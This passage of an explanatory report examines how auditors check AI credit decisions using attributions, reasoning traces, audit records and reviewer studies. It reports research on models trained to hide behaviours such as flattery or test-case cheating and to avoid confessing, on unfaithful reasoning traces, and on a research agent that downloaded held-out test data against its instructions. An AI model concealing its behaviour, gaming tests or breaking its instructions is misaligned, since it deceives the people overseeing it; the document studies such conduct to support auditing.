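*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a later impossibility result that requires only a very simple function and one group of correlated features. The paper also has a positive result for attributions that give one number to a whole group. This is little help to the lender's reviewer, who needs to know the postcode's separate effect, because income and postcode are correlated and would be in the same group.

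As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply querying the model many times. For a single feature, they describe a test with no false alarms that finds a sensitive feature with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, L is the steepest slope the model can have, and n is the number of queries. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five random queries give a 92% chance of success. The number of queries needed rises steeply when many features have to change together. For ten features, the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries for a similar result. Nobody is likely to know L for a large language model, so a reviewer couldn't use the formula to set a sample size, but it does show why testing one named entry directly takes few queries.

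### Explanations that save an auditor work

Some explanations do help, at least for simple models. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a feature can change a model's decision. The auditor sends cases to the model's owner, who returns a decision and an explanation for each. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs like the lender's until the two decisions in a pair differ. If the postcode changes the decision in 40 of every 1,000 pairs, sending 74 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one where it does.

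A single query for a counterfactual explanation can reveal whether a model uses a feature such as postcode. A counterfactual is the closest case that would get the opposite decision, for example the same applicant with a slightly higher income. A linear model adds up weighted features and refuses anyone whose total is below a cut-off. The shortest way across the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the counterfactual keeps the same postcode only if the postcode's weight is zero.

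For a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to its input, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. On credit-default data, auditors with these paths needed 17 to 54 queries on average, depending on the tree's size, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing. Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors, ranges of values within which the decision stays the same. Anchors can be useless in the worst case, but typical ones cut the number of queries by more than half on one income dataset.

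These savings depend on the owner being honest. If all the answers come from another model, the auditor cannot tell. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking the anchors takes more queries than auditing without them. Counterfactuals are partly easier to check, since the auditor can submit one and see whether the decision changes, but showing that no closer case exists can be very hard.

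XAudit is consistent with the impossibility theorem because a counterfactual is a claim about a particular decision, which a query can test, whereas a Shapley value is an average over a reference group. Yadav and colleagues didn't examine SHAP, and a language model is neither linear nor a decision tree, so a reviewer of the lender's model shouldn't expect the same reduction in queries. Reviewers should still prefer explanations they can test by querying the model.

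### Language models' own explanations of credit risk

The lender's model also produces written explanations, which a reviewer might compare with its attributions. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using three small open-weight language models and real loans from the American platform LendingClub. The models estimated the probability of repayment from 21 entries about each loan. In separate prompts, the researchers named one entry at a time and asked whether it would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared these answers with SHAP values for 250 loans.

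All three models answered that the debt-to-income ratio has a negative effect. The SHAP values matched this for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B, high ratios appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. For the loan's risk grade, the answers and SHAP values matched in all three models. The paper's abstract says that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, while its analysis says that they often do align, with notable exceptions. The analysis shows only these two features in detail, and the evidence supports its milder claim.

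Even the mismatch for Gemma-2-9B is hard to interpret. The question about debt didn't refer to any particular loan, so the answer may reflect what the model had read about lending rather than how it made its estimates. The SHAP values are also an uncertain standard, because their reference group was five typical borrowers found by k-means, the shortcut that can give results far from those of the full group. The researchers also removed addresses from the data, so the study can't show whether a model's answers would reveal that it had used a postcode.

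The length of the loan was among the three most important entries for LightGBM, a conventional statistical model trained on the same loans, but had almost no effect on two of the language models. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment and lowered that of all three language models. Some of these differences may arise because the grade, the finer sub-grade and the interest rate all reflect risk, so an attribution can divide the importance among them in many ways. Still, a lender shouldn't use attributions from a simple scoring model to explain what its language model does.

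In the study, explaining one loan took about 440 calls to the language model, even with the reference group cut to five. That would be enough calls to run 220 of the lender's pairs, about three times the 74 needed to detect a postcode effect that occurs in 4% of cases.

### What has to accompany an attribution

Attributions are most useful for suggesting where to look, for example when nobody has yet thought of testing the postcode. An evaluator can compute them for a few dozen cases, then run paired tests on the entries that rank highest. A low rank shouldn't excuse an entry such as the postcode from testing, given how easily a company can lower it. If a report uses an attribution as evidence, it should include:

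- the method, the software version and the exact output that the numbers explain
- the reference group as a data file, with the reason for choosing it and the name of whoever chose it
- the settings, including the sample size, the random seed, the encoding of each entry and the rule for filling in missing ones
- the results of repeated runs with different seeds, including how often the top features changed
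- a test in which the evaluator changes the named feature in realistic cases and leaves everything else alone.

For an internal feature, the third item should also include the model layer the feature came from, and the last item would be a steering test. The report should record who or what labelled the feature and include examples of the text that activates it.

The change test will rarely reproduce the attribution exactly. In the two-entry example, with all applicants as the reference group, the postcode's Shapley value is 0.25. If the evaluator keeps the applicant's income and swaps in other applicants' postcodes, the applicant's refusal probability falls from 0.60 to an average of 0.30, a drop of 0.30. The figures differ because the Shapley value also includes the postcode's effect when the model isn't given the income, which never happens with a real applicant. A regulator who wants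 to know how much living in Southside raised this applicant's refusal probability should use the drop of 0.30.

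## Putting traces and attributions in one report

A direct test like this has to start from a suspicion, because nobody can try every change to every application. One way to find one is to look for conflicts between a decision's reasoning trace and its feature attribution. A trace can be wrong because the model leaves out something that influenced it, and an attribution can be wrong because of its reference group or settings, so an error in one may not appear in the other.

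### Conflicts as a guide to where to look

Suppose again that the lender's model refuses 240 Southside applicants, 40 of them because of the postcode. The traces mention the district for ten of those 40 and for none of the other 200. Suppose also that the attributions put the postcode among the top three entries for 24 of the 40 and, wrongly, for 40 of the other 200. If the errors in the traces are unrelated to those in the attributions, the refusals divide as follows.

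| Trace | Attribution | Refusals | Caused by the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the district | Any rank | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Doesn't mention it | Postcode in the top three | 58 | 18 (31%) |
| Doesn't mention it | Postcode lower down | 172 | 12 (7%) |

A reviewer would find a postcode effect in nearly a third of the 58 cases where the accounts conflict, compared with a sixth of all 240. The bottom row still contains 12 refusals that the postcode caused. If the attribution tends to fail on the same applicants as the trace, that number rises to as many as 16. The test pairs show which refusals the postcode caused, so the lender can measure these rates before using the method on real customers, who have no twin in Northside.

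When the trace and the attribution conflict, either could be wrong. If the postcode ranks high in the attribution but never appears in the trace, the trace may be unfaithful, or the attribution method may have credited the postcode with the effect of income. If the postcode appears in the trace but ranks low in the attribution, the model may have listed every entry on the form, whether or not it used them. To find out, the reviewer has to change the postcode and check whether the result changes.

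*Pando* (2026) gives some support for collecting both traces and attributions. In its tests, an AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of a white-box tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, white-box tools did no better than ordinary questioning. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, attributions based on gradients helped, although most other white-box methods did not. A reviewer rarely knows in advance whether a trace is faithful, so it makes sense to collect an attribution too.

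### What agreement doesn't prove

A trace and an attribution can agree by chance, especially if a few reasons are common. Suppose the traces give debts as the main reason for 80% of refusals and income for the rest, while the attributions rank debts first for 70% and income first for the rest. If each trace were paired with the attribution of another applicant chosen at random, the two would still agree in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. Reported agreement of 65% would therefore be barely better than chance. An evaluator can find this baseline by shuffling the attributions among the applicants and counting the matches again.

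The accounts may also share a mistake. If the software that prepares the applications drops a digit from someone's income, both the trace and the attribution may correctly explain a decision based on the wrong income. If an AI system labels the model's internal features after reading the trace, its labels may just repeat the trace. And a lender that produces both accounts can choose settings that make them match.

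The trace itself also influences the decision. To compute an attribution, the evaluator changes entries on the form and must choose whether the model writes a new trace each time. If the evaluator keeps the old trace, the model may follow the old reasoning despite the changed entry, and the attribution will then understate that entry's effect. The report should specify which option the evaluator chose and why, because the two can give different results.

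Some researchers have automated the comparison between a trace and a model's internal states. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that maps how features inside a model influence one another as it writes each sentence of a trace. The program also maps how the written sentences relate to one another, then scores the mismatch between the two maps. It matched existing human labels of "faithful" or "unfaithful" on 69% to 78% of traces, depending on the dataset, while an AI judge that relied mainly on the text matched them on 53% to 74%. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a program with a similar aim that also beat an AI judge.

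These results are encouraging, but the program is wrong about at least one trace in five, so it is only good enough for choosing which traces to read. The study by Shen, Tan and colleagues used a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the program often did much worse when it was trained on mathematics and tested on something else, or the reverse. The second map also uses the model's internal states, so the two maps aren't fully independent.

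### Finding the step where an agent failed

The lender's model makes one decision per application, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps, and a reviewer will want to know which one went wrong. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions and traces in both settings.

To test attributions for single decisions, the researchers trained two classifiers to separate IT job adverts from other adverts, then checked whether the attributions ranked the words in the same order after small changes to the input. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies but only 0.61 for a small neural network.

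The agent analysis used logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. An AI judge, GPT-5, read each log without knowing whether the agent had succeeded and flagged six kinds of fault. In the airline tasks, the fault most closely linked to failure was inconsistent state tracking, such as working from out-of-date booking details. The judge flagged it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this flag and 73.5% of those without it.

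The pattern did not appear in the web tasks, but only two of those runs succeeded, so there was little to compare. The airline figure is also weak evidence because it is the largest of six differences in a set of 50 runs. In addition, the percentages imply 19 failures and 31 successes, whereas the paper's summary of the same runs gives 22 and 28.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attributions can't reliably locate failures in agents' runs and that trace-based checks can. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it may seem. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a simple model to predict success from the flags, and computed SHAP values for that model. The flags contained no information about individual steps, so the SHAP values could not have identified the step where a run failed.

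The averages also did not show the direction of each effect. The judge flagged tool errors more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), yet tool correctness came third in the SHAP ranking, almost level with state tracking. A reader who saw only the ranking might take tool errors for a major cause of failure.

The study reports no human check of the judge's flags, and other work suggests that finding the decisive step in a failed run is hard even with a full log. *FALAT* (2026) presents a program that picked the right step in 46.0% of failed runs in one collection and 29.1% in a harder one, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier program. A report that names the step where a run failed still needs to be checked against the log.

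### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose never giving an explanation on its own. Their Minimal Explanation Packet contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and a verification signal that indicates how far to trust it. The table applies the idea to the Southside applicant whose refusal probability was 35%, compared with an average of 22%. The entries are invented.

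| Part | Trace | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Her debts are too high for her income" | Debts add 9 points, postcode adds 6, income subtracts 2 |
| Linked evidence and context | Application, full trace, decision letter, model version | Application, reference group, settings, random seed |
| Verification signal | Halving her debts lowers the probability to 24% | Five repeat runs give the same top two entries, and a Northside postcode lowers the probability to 28% |

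Each column looks sound by itself. Her debts did matter, as stated in the trace, but only the second column shows that the postcode mattered too. The last entry in that column shows this with a direct test, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the attribution.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) expand the packet in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey that shares several researchers with the first study. Their version, which is closer to an audit trail, adds the agent's plan with the alternatives it rejected, the inputs and outputs of its tools, hashes, signatures, timestamps, any differences in treatment between groups, and an estimate of energy use. They also sketch an automatic gate that would hold back a decision and alert a person if a signature were missing, a hash didn't match, the agent's actions departed too far from its plan, or the gap between groups were too large.

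The survey does not test the packet or the gate, and users would have to set the last two limits themselves. More importantly, a packet could pass all four checks even if its evidence was unrelated to its explanation. For example, a hash can confirm that nobody has altered an attribution, but not that it belongs to the right applicant.

### Internal evidence in 600 policy reports

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how an AI evaluator uses evidence of this kind, including evidence from the wrong case. The study combined evidence from a text with white-box evidence from a model that had read the text. It did not use reasoning traces, so it is more relevant to the value of mixing evidence than to traces.

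Yoo took 60 passages from laws and policy documents on AI, including the EU's AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The evaluator, a small open-weight model called Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote a report on each passage that identified the issues, the people or bodies involved and their duties, with citations. The internal evidence came from an even smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. For each passage, the evaluator wrote ten reports with the same instructions but different evidence:

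- the passage alone
- the passage with surface evidence, meaning sentences picked out because they contain words such as "risk" or "compliance"
- the passage with one type of internal evidence (five versions, using the logit lens, steering, sparse-autoencoder features with or without human-revised labels, or plain-language guesses about the model's activity)
- the passage with a combined package of internal evidence
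- the passage with a hybrid package, which joined the surface evidence to the combined package
- the passage with a shuffled package, in which the internal evidence came from another passage and the evaluator did not know it.

That made 600 reports. Five human reviewers shared the work of checking them. They first wrote down what a good report should contain, using only the passages, and then scored 240 reports, covering four of the ten versions, from 1 to 5. Grounding means that the main claims rest on specific words in the passage. Misuse means overreading internal evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant items, so a lower score is better.

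| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With the combined internal package, the evaluator cited 10.13 items per report, up from 3.87 with surface evidence. But grounding fell from 4.52 to 3.25, worsening for 53 of the 60 passages and improving for none. The extra citations made the reports look better supported, even though their claims had weaker support in the passage.

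The hybrid package kept grounding almost unchanged and raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92. For example, one Chinese passage requires inspectors to keep information confidential and lets people report violations. The evaluator concentrated on confidentiality when it had only internal evidence, but with the hybrid package it covered both subjects and tied them closely to the text. The overall gain was small, with usefulness rising for 17 passages, falling for 3 and staying the same for 40. Two reviewers who scored the same 80 reports gave identical usefulness scores only 53% of the time. They agreed no more often on grounding, but the fall in grounding was more than five times as large as the rise in usefulness.

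Misuse rose from 1.00 with the surface package to 2.13 with the hybrid package. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the surface package contained no internal evidence to misuse and so always got the lowest score. The combined internal package is a more informative comparison. It scored 2.50, so adding surface evidence reduced misuse a little but did not remove it.

The evaluator cited evidence more often when it was easy to read. In the combined package, it cited 93.2% of the sparse-autoencoder items, which had labels such as "transparency", but only 3.1% of the steering items. To test how much of this internal activity affected Gemma's answers, Yoo copied internal states from one question into an altered version and checked whether the original answer came back. For questions about whether a rule was binding, this worked only at the very end of the prompt, in two of the model's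 26 layers, and failed when the prompt format changed. For questions about who held authority, it didn't work anywhere. The readable labels therefore suggested a much broader explanation than the test supported.

### Largely correct reports with irrelevant evidence

The shuffled package tested whether the evaluator checked that its evidence was relevant, and it evidently did not. It cited 9.65 items per report, nearly as many as with the right package, and 95.9% of the sparse-autoencoder items, a slightly larger share than before. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. These reports were largely right about the passage but cited evidence from a different one. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that any evidence was weak.

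A reviewer who checked only the conclusions could have approved all 39. The evaluator got them right because it could read the passage, so the internal evidence may have contributed little. The wrong evidence also did harm, since correctness was lower than with surface evidence for 54 of the 60 passages.

The study has serious limits. It used one small evaluator and one small source of internal evidence, and a more capable evaluator might notice the mismatch. The hybrid package contained 22.97 items on average and the surface package 3.27, so the gain in usefulness could come from the amount of evidence as much as from the mixture. The reviewers were told to look for misuse, so the study doesn't show whether human auditors would be misled by such a report in their ordinary work.

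Internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task, because what a law requires doesn't depend on what happens inside Gemma. In the loan test, however, the internal evidence would come from the model under test and could reveal something its letters don't.

### Do white-box tools help find hidden behaviour?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a task where internal evidence ought to matter more. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI evaluator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

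With ordinary chat alone, the evaluator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts that, for example, made the model being tested continue a piece of text or begin its answer with particular words.

White-box tools helped only with the easier subjects. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A regulator would be most interested in these harder subjects, because they conceal their behaviour well.

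Even accurate evidence often failed to improve the result, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the evaluator didn't use the tool it was given, and it ignored one text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the tool misled it. Steering a model towards honesty made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the evaluator received relevant evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. When one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the evaluator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

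White-box tools did help in some cases. On one group of models that were biased against AI regulation, the evaluator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with sparse-autoencoder features. The features led it to ask about AI policy, and it used the models' answers to confirm the bias, which is a sensible use of white-box evidence. But with two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

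These models had artificially planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* notes that it is unclear whether results from such models carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted medical biases, an evaluator without white-box tools did better on models that more readily put their bias into words (correlation 0.79). A high success rate may therefore mean only that the model readily stated its bias. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools such as activation oracles, which describe a model's internal states in plain language, still give AI investigators no clear gains.

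### Rules for a combined report

These studies support three rules for combining several kinds of evidence in one report. The first is to link each claim to the exact items behind it, instead of attaching one large package to the whole report. Yoo's format required such links, so the reviewers could see that the evidence belonged to another passage. In the loan test, the claim that the model penalises Southside applicants should link to the pairs in which it refused only the Southside applicant, then to any trace or attribution that helps explain those refusals. The second rule is to show both the trace and the attribution if they conflict, along with the result of changing the postcode. The third is to label a claim "hypothesis" if it rests only on an internal feature.

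Another rule is to cap the number of items the evaluator receives for each claim, but the support for this is weaker. In Yoo's study, larger packages were associated with more misuse (a rank correlation of 0.455) but not with more usefulness (−0.029), though the packages also differed in kind. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their white-box tools in several stages because it was too long and noisy for the evaluator. No study has established the right number, so the plan should set a limit and a rule for choosing the items. Otherwise, an evaluator could use the cap as an excuse to drop unfavourable evidence. The full record should remain available to the reviewer.

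The last rule is to run a shuffled control on the evaluator that writes the report. For the lender, it could work like this:

1. Choose 30 applications at random and keep their forms and decision letters.
2. Replace the trace and attribution for each with those of another applicant, changing the names and reference numbers to match.
3. Have the same evaluator write its report with the same instructions, without telling it about the swap.
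4. Count how many reports rely on the wrong evidence, and how many point out the mismatch.
5. Do the same with 30 unswapped applications, to find out how often the evaluator complains about evidence that is correct.

The reference numbers have to match because software could otherwise reject the swapped files without anyone considering their content. The swap also has to create a mismatch that the evaluator could notice, which it won't if both applicants had high debts and the attributions give debt as the reason for both refusals. The fifth step guards against an evaluator that calls all evidence weak. Such an evaluator would get a perfect score on the swapped cases but be useless on the others.

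Thirty cases are enough to expose an evaluator as careless as the one in Yoo's study, but not to certify a good one. An evaluator that catches all 30 swaps could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. The control also tests only for evidence from the wrong case, so it would miss an attribution that belongs to the right applicant but gives the postcode too little weight.

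## Whether reviewers find more errors with these records

The shuffled control tests the AI system that writes the report, but the person who reads the report can miss errors too. To measure how often this happens, researchers put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into a record and count how many the reviewers find. So far the reviewers have mostly been crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), students, researchers or other AI systems. Few trials have used regulators' own staff, and none of these experiments did.

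### Missing steps are the hardest errors to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested 800 crowdworkers. Each person saw one picture, a short description of what someone was doing, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The first question was whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some traces were sound, and each of the others had one deliberately inserted error. The table gives the results, with an invented equivalent from the loan test for each kind of trace.

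| Trace | Equivalent in the loan evaluator's trace | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing important is missing or wrong | 15.5% |
| Omission | Counts the refusals without mentioning the 60 timeouts | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | Gives 240 Southside refusals in one line and 204 in another | 69.0% |
| Hallucination | Cites a server fault that never happened | 66.3% |

Readers caught 39.4% of omissions, and some of those catches may have been luck, since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none. Readers can compare the two statements in a contradiction, but nothing in the text marks where a step is missing. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common error they found in the ordinary reasoning of six models.

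A run log ought to help, because it would show 60 timeouts that the trace never mentions. But the crowdworkers could also compare the reasoning with the picture and the description, and they still missed most of the omissions. Having software list the mismatches between log and trace is probably safer than giving reviewers both and hoping they compare them.

People who missed an error relied on the model almost as much as people who read a sound trace. Their agreement with the verdict averaged 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.21 for people who read sound traces and 3.30 for people who reported the error. This is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. However, the experiment can't show whether agreeing with the verdict made readers look less closely or finding nothing wrong made them readier to agree.

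Readers also reported errors less often when the trace was worded confidently. They reported an error in 50.4% of traces with hesitant wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures seem to include traces without errors, because they average about 46%, while the detection rates for the three kinds of error average about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. The effect was largest for omissions, which readers already found hardest to detect.

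### The layouts people like and the ones that help

Readers are also poor judges of which layout helps them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six layouts on 50 people recruited through university class announcements. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems in all six layouts. The researchers kept only the problems it got right every time, then inserted errors into some of the reasoning traces.

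| Layout | Preferred it overall | Reported an error in a correct trace | Picked out the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
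| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The most popular layout, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding the faulty step. Participants most often said that the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, but that layout produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates depend on very few answers. They are consistent with 2 people out of 26 for plain reasoning and 5 out of 24 for the series of smaller problems, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between 95.5% and 57.1% is less likely to be chance, but the layouts weren't tested with quite the same errors. For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers seeded errors only into the smaller-problems and template layouts.

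The traces also averaged fewer than four steps, so the study is weak evidence about records with hundreds. People who read long traces do ask for more structure. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were long and repetitive, lacked a summary, and made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises. A regulator choosing a layout should test how many errors its reviewers find with it rather than rely on which layout they prefer.

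### Guessing which sentence mattered

A reviewer may also read a trace to learn why the model reached its conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people are barely better than chance at one part of this task, identifying which earlier sentences influenced a later one. The researchers used traces in which two models solved school arithmetic problems. To test what had influenced a sentence, they deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write that sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

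They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions of this kind. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the given sentence. Participants picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and taking longer over a question didn't help. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

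In one trace, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the given sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A more natural guess is an earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem, but deleting that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the figures in the problem itself.

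People can still check a trace's statements against the log. But if a reviewer reads in the trace that defaults are common in Southside and concludes that this remark led to the refusal, they are making the kind of inference that these participants usually got wrong. Deleting the remark and running the model again would be a better test of whether it did.

### Older experiments on attributions

The best-known experiments on attributions and similar explanations date from 2021 and 2022, before today's language models, and their results are not encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. People who could see how the model weighted each feature were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information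 to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was right.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to an audit. They trained models to rely on a misleading signal in the data and tested whether attributions and two other kinds of explanation would expose it. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know which signal to look for. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on such a signal when it didn't.

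This weakens the case for using attributions to suggest what to test, because a reviewer who doesn't already suspect the postcode may get no useful hint from them.

### Eight reviewers, with and without the full record

The most encouraging experiment with people is also the smallest. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that carries out research projects and saves its queries, results and code at every step. The researchers used it to produce a paper on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, then inserted statements that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight reviewers had up to an hour each to find the errors. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved record and an AI assistant that could search it and answer questions.

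| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full record and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the four reviewers | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a seeded error | 1 | 14 |
| Seeded errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is very large, though with four people in each group, one or two unusually good reviewers could account for part of it. A more serious problem is that the second group received the record and the assistant together. An hour may be too short for anyone to use such a record without help, and the assistant might have found some of the errors from the paper and code alone. A group with the record but no assistant would have shown how much the record itself contributed, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to require one.

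The assistant also made mistakes. It told one reviewer that the paper contained a numerical error, and withdrew the claim only after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. A reviewer with more automation bias might have copied the false claim into the findings. In the second group, 19 of the 33 findings matched no seeded error. Some of these may be real flaws that nobody planted, and others false alarms.

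The record did expose one serious error that nobody had seeded. The assistant discovered that the research system had downloaded the held-out test data against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the state saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again. Without saved states, they would have had to repeat the whole project.

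Some older evidence supports giving reviewers an assistant. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

Chen and colleagues built a visual tool for the same purpose. It marks suspect steps in a trace and draws lines from each to the steps that depend on it. One user, a mathematics student, traced a wrong answer in a 97-step trace back to a subtraction. The problem required borrowing one from the thousands, but the model hadn't reduced that digit. Sixteen users rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings don't show that people found more errors with the tool than by reading the text. Lim and colleagues' results are also a reason not to trust such ratings.

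On 13 traces that people had checked sentence by sentence, the tool caught 80.1% of the errors on average, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt caught 65.8%, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms, reasoning that a user can dismiss a false flag more quickly than search a long trace for a missed error. This makes sense if users check each flag, but less so if there are so many that they start to ignore them.

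### What AI reviewers gain from the record

AI reviewers can check far more cases than eight people can. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor evidently missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

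A record also has to be well organised. The same model did worse with the records of two other research systems. In one case, a report gave 58.7% for a measure of data coverage when the true figure was 44.3%. The model caught the error in only three of six audits, because the summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, a report had dropped a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The model missed this in all three audits because the evidence, though in the record, was scattered across separate experiments. DiscoveryAgent's own developers ran this comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

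The benefit of logs also depends on the kind of error. When Luo and colleagues gave their AI classifier the logs and code as well as the finished paper, its accuracy rose by 34.5 percentage points for misuse of test data, but by only 15 points for badly chosen tests and 16.5 points for selective reporting. Logs alone can't establish whether a test suits its purpose, because that is partly a matter of judgement.

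The large gain for misuse of test data is partly due to the study's design. Such cases were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers inserted them into the code and changed the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained the evidence. A real evaluator might misuse test data without leaving such a clear trace.

Omissions were also the hardest errors for AI reviewers to catch. Park and colleagues gave the crowdworkers' task to six models, which caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of hallucinations. Asking again didn't help much, as 58% of the omissions went undetected every time in a repeat test with five attempts at each trace.

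Changing the question helped more. Reviewers caught 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error, with false alarms on 20% of sound traces in both cases. When the prompt asked specifically about omissions, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50% of sound traces.

### When the reviewer can overrule the result

False alarms do more damage if the reviewer can change the result. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small open-weight models reviewed proposals to adopt one of seven policies in an invented task. Of the policies that stayed within a limit protecting one person, the correct choice was the one closest to the wishes of all seven people affected. When the reviewer's recommendation took effect automatically, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

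Requiring reviewers to fill in a fuller audit record did not reliably improve their decisions. Ali added a field to the review form for the total distance between the recommended policy and people's wishes. Over 288 reviews, Qwen3-8B's final choice was the best policy 17 times, down from 23. For Mistral-Small the number rose from 24 to 34, but the share of its final choices that respected the limit fell from 99.0% to 94.4%, and 38 of its replies didn't fit the required format. Both versions of the form came with the same information about the policies, so the result is a reason for caution about longer forms but doesn't show that more evidence is useless.

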